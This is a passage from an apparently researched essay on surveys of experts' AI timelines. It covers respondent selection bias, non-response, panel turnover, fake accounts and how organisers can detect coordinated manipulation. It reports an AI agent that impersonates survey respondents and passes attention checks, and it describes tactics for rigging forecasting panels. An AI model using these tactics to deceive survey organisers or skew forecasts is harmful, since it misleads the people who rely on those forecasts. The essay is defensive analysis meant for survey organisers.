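| AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | Mostly people who saw it on X or in a newsletter | The same | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival | AI can automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
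| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Invited specialists and people they recommended | AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The ESPAI and AI Digest surveys make the best comparison because they asked nearly the same question at nearly the same time and got dates 12 years apart. Some of that gap could come from the method, since the ESPAI date comes from averaging fitted curves and the AI Digest date is a median. But when the 2023 ESPAI asked people directly when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years, or 2043. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in who answered.

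Epoch AI describes the AI Digest respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Their inexperience is unlikely to explain their early dates, because Grace and colleagues found no significant link between ESPAI respondents' time in the field and their timelines, though they had this information for only about 200 people. A simpler explanation is that people who choose to follow news about AI's growing abilities already expect those abilities to grow quickly.

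The same applies even more to the AI safety leaders. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to build a career around its dangers, so few such people will attend a summit on the subject. The middle half of the leaders' dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and this close agreement may reflect who attended more than the evidence about AI.

It is harder to say how much of the 17-year gap between the leaders and LEAP comes from membership, because the questions also differ. LEAP's milestone is easier to reach in that it leaves out physical work, but it also requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, which makes it harder.

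### Checking who didn't answer

Grace and colleagues had a list of everyone they invited in 2023, so they could look up people who hadn't answered. Nobody can do this for a survey that spreads through social media. They compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

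Uneven participation biases a timeline only if the groups also give different dates, and most of these characteristics had no significant link with the answers. The main exception was region. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines that could do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. They made up about 39% of the respondents who reported a region. If they were 84% as likely as average to respond, they were about 46% of the people invited, and giving them that weight would bring the date forward by roughly

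(46% − 39%) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years

This is tiny compared with the 69 years between the survey's two wordings.

People's opinions may also affect whether they take part. Critics of ESPAI have suspected that its figures on human extinction are high because worried researchers were more willing to respond. AI Impacts replied in 2025 that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. It also found that respondents who had thought very little about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as respondents overall.

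That is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure. But who responds still matters, because Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue. A survey answered only by such people would have produced a figure nearly twice as high.

AI Impacts also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, and argues that even this would have little effect. The arithmetic supports this. Those people would be about 8.5% of everyone invited. If they had taken part at the same rate as the others, and had all given lower risks than every actual respondent, the median would have fallen to the 45th percentile of the published answers. AI Impacts says that percentile is 5%, the same as the published median. An organiser would have to repeat the calculation for timelines, where neighbouring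 percentiles can be years apart.

AI Impacts suggests a more direct test, in which some people are paid much more than $50 to see whether the reluctant people this attracts answer differently.

Based on figures from Murphy and colleagues, about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's recruitment lists completed at least one survey, compared with ESPAI's participation rate of 15%. LEAP's rate was 11% for policy specialists and 3.5% for people in industry. Weighting can restore the balance between groups, but it gives some individuals more influence. To raise the share of staff from top AI companies from 8% to 16%, LEAP had to weight each of their answers more than twice as heavily as other people's. If the few who took part from a group are unusual or dishonest, weighting their answers more heavily increases the distortion in the results.

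LEAP also let the people it invited recommend others, which added 172 invitations. The recommended people had to meet one of LEAP's other criteria or have enough academic citations, but this requirement excluded only seven of those who enrolled. Recommendations help an organiser find good people it has missed. They would also help a group with one member already on the panel add more.

### When the panel changes but nobody's mind does

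Suppose 300 panellists estimate the chance that AI will pass a milestone by 2035. Of these, 240 give an average of 30% and the other 60 give an average of 20%, so the headline is 28%. The 60 then leave, and 60 new people join who give an average of 60%. The headline becomes

(240 × 30% + 60 × 60%) / 300 = 36%

It has risen by eight points although nobody has changed their mind. If the panel stays the same size, an organiser can split any change in the mean into two parts:

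change = share who stayed × their average change + share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

Here the first part is zero and the second is 0.2 × 40 points, or eight points.

Departures alone can have the same effect. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second, then by 4% between the second and third. If the experts who left after the first survey had given answers ten points lower than those who stayed, their departure would have raised the average by 2.3 points. Dropout can also differ widely between groups. In the XPT, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, enough to pull a combined average towards the superforecasters' answers.

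*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that comparing the same people's answers over time may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in spring 2026, when it repeated a question from LEAP's first survey nine months earlier. The question was how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

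Both times, 264 experts and superforecasters answered. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered, turnover can't explain either increase. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of the 264 going up by more than one level, 11% going down by more than one, and 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer.

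This matched comparison covers only the people who stayed, who may be more interested in AI than those who left. It also can't rule out collusion among them. If 20 of the 264 had agreed to raise their answers by two levels, the overall average would have gone up by 0.15, three quarters of the experts' actual increase. A patient group could join a panel, answer honestly in the first round, and then be counted among those who stayed when it manipulates later rounds.

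### Fake accounts and AI-written answers

How well a median resists manipulation depends on the share of accounts giving false forecasts, so it offers little protection on an open platform where one person can easily create many accounts. On a question with 100 honest forecasters, 25 fake accounts would be 20% of the total and could move a simple median to about the 63rd percentile of the honest answers. On a question with 1,900 honest forecasters, roughly the number behind the Metaculus date for general AI, the same shift would take 475 fake accounts. Creating that many by hand would be a lot of work, but software could automate it.

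Organisers have traditionally used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch fake and careless respondents, but these checks no longer work well. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI agent that fills in online surveys as a consistent, invented person. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. At that rate, ten independent checks would catch only about 2% of such agents.

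Expert panels require more from respondents than ordinary surveys do, but language models can supply most of it. LEAP's experts explain their forecasts in 92 words on average, which a model can write in seconds. LEAP also records the time people actively spend on each survey. The median for experts is 44 minutes, but software can keep a window active for that long.

A genuine expert might also have a chatbot answer the survey. ESPAI's private links make it hard for outsiders to take part, but respondents get a flat $50 for a survey that takes about 16 minutes, however carefully they answer. Chatbot answers do harm even if nobody intends manipulation, because answers from similar models add little independent information.

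### What it costs to keep impostors out

Inviting named people is the most reliable defence against fake accounts. But it excludes anyone the organiser has never heard of, so it usually misses the brilliant amateurs an open platform can find. Selection rules based on citations also favour established academics over engineers who publish little.

Stricter identity checks make duplicate accounts harder to create but may discourage participation. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* limits each person to one account, asks for background information and an email address for payment, and warns that people who don't engage seriously with the surveys may be disqualified. An email address is weak proof of identity, since anyone can create several. Stronger proof, such as a passport or an employer's confirmation, may put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous,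 including company staff whose honest forecast would embarrass their employer.

An organiser can check identities without revealing them to other participants. The RAND Forecasting Initiative shows forecasters only each other's usernames and doesn't connect those usernames to names or email addresses. Hiding identities protects honest people from pressure and makes a secret agreement harder to enforce, because its members can't easily tell who kept their promise. Publishing everyone's exact answers, which is otherwise good practice, weakens this protection because a conspirator could agree to report 37.41% and later point to that number as proof. Rounding published answers to the nearest whole percentage point would remove most such signatures.

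Weighting accounts by their track records makes new fake accounts almost useless. But it also gives honest newcomers little influence and requires people to keep the same account for years, which makes them easier to identify. A good record also no longer shows that the forecaster is human. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Metaculus contest in which AI systems compete on about 300 questions, and the organisers then test a combination of the best systems against about ten expert forecasters. Someone with access to a strong AI forecaster could build up twenty trusted accounts at once, then use them all to submit false forecasts about AGI.

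### Signs of a coordinated shift

Suppose the same 300 verified people answer twice, and their average date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2045. Turnover and fake accounts can't be the cause, so either people honestly changed their minds or some of them agreed to report a later date. An organiser can look for several signs of such an agreement, though honest forecasters can also produce each of them.

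**Timing.** An honest shift should usually follow some news. In LEAP's spring survey, for example, only people who answered in the last four days could have used METR's much higher time horizon. If earlier respondents had shifted just as far, the cause would have to be something else. An organiser can check this by recording when each answer arrives. But honest insiders may know things before they become public, and a coordinated group can wait for a suitable news story and exaggerate its response.

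The organiser can add control questions that no group is likely to care about, such as next year's oil price. If the panel's answers to these also shift or become more extreme, the cause may be a new survey design or a change in how people use probabilities. A shift only in the AGI forecasts is more suspicious, but real news about AI would also cause one.

Comparing forecasters' answers to related questions can help detect a coordinated shift. Someone who pushes their AGI forecast back five years might also be expected to lower their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. A group could falsify those forecasts too, but the benchmark questions resolve soon, so its members would lose some of their accuracy rewards. However, people can also honestly change their view of AGI without changing their benchmark forecasts.

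**Similar written reasons.** Identical sentences from people who supposedly worked alone are strong evidence of copying, but similar arguments are not, because honest experts read the same reports. Many explanations are also too vague to compare. When Epoch AI read the 33 explanations AI Digest respondents gave for their revenue forecasts, it could tell which measure of revenue the person meant in only 11. AI tools weaken the test further, because conspirators can ask a chatbot to reword one argument fifty ways. Honest panellists who use the same chatbot to tidy up their writing may also sound alike.

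A shrinking spread is an unreliable sign of coordination, because honest forecasts can also bunch together and some secret agreements widen the spread. Suppose honest forecasts average 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years. If a tenth of the panel switches to 2065, the standard deviation rises to about 11.2 years, and an organiser watching only for bunching would miss the group. Looking for an unexpected cluster anywhere in the answers would work better, although honest forecasters also cluster on round numbers such as 2050.

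### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good test will mostly flag honest shifts if coordination is rare. Suppose 5% of sharp shifts are coordinated, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 sharp shifts:

| | Coordinated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged shifts are coordinated, so a flagged shift has about a 17% chance of being coordinated. That is more than three times the original 5%, but the shift is still probably honest. To raise that chance to 50%, the test would have to flag only about 4% of honest shifts while still catching 80% of coordinated ones.

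A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates, both tests would flag 32 coordinated shifts and 38 honest ones, and the chance of coordination would rise to 46%. But the tests described above tend to make the same mistakes, because an important report can make honest people cite the same evidence and bunch together. If the second test wrongly flags 60% of the honest shifts that the first one flagged, a shift flagged by both has only a 22% chance of being coordinated.

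These error rates are invented, and an organiser would struggle to measure real ones because there are no confirmed cases of coordinated shifts in AI surveys. The organiser could estimate the false alarm rate by running its tests on past shifts that followed obvious news. To estimate how often the tests catch coordinated shifts, it could secretly ask some volunteers to collude in a trial survey, although they may be less careful than people with a real stake.

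An organiser that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse the panel in 190 of the 230 flagged cases. Honest experts would then have good reason to leave, and their departure could also move the forecast. So an organiser shouldn't delete answers or accuse anyone because of a flag. It can ask the experts whose forecasts changed most why they changed, and publish the aggregate both with and without their answers.
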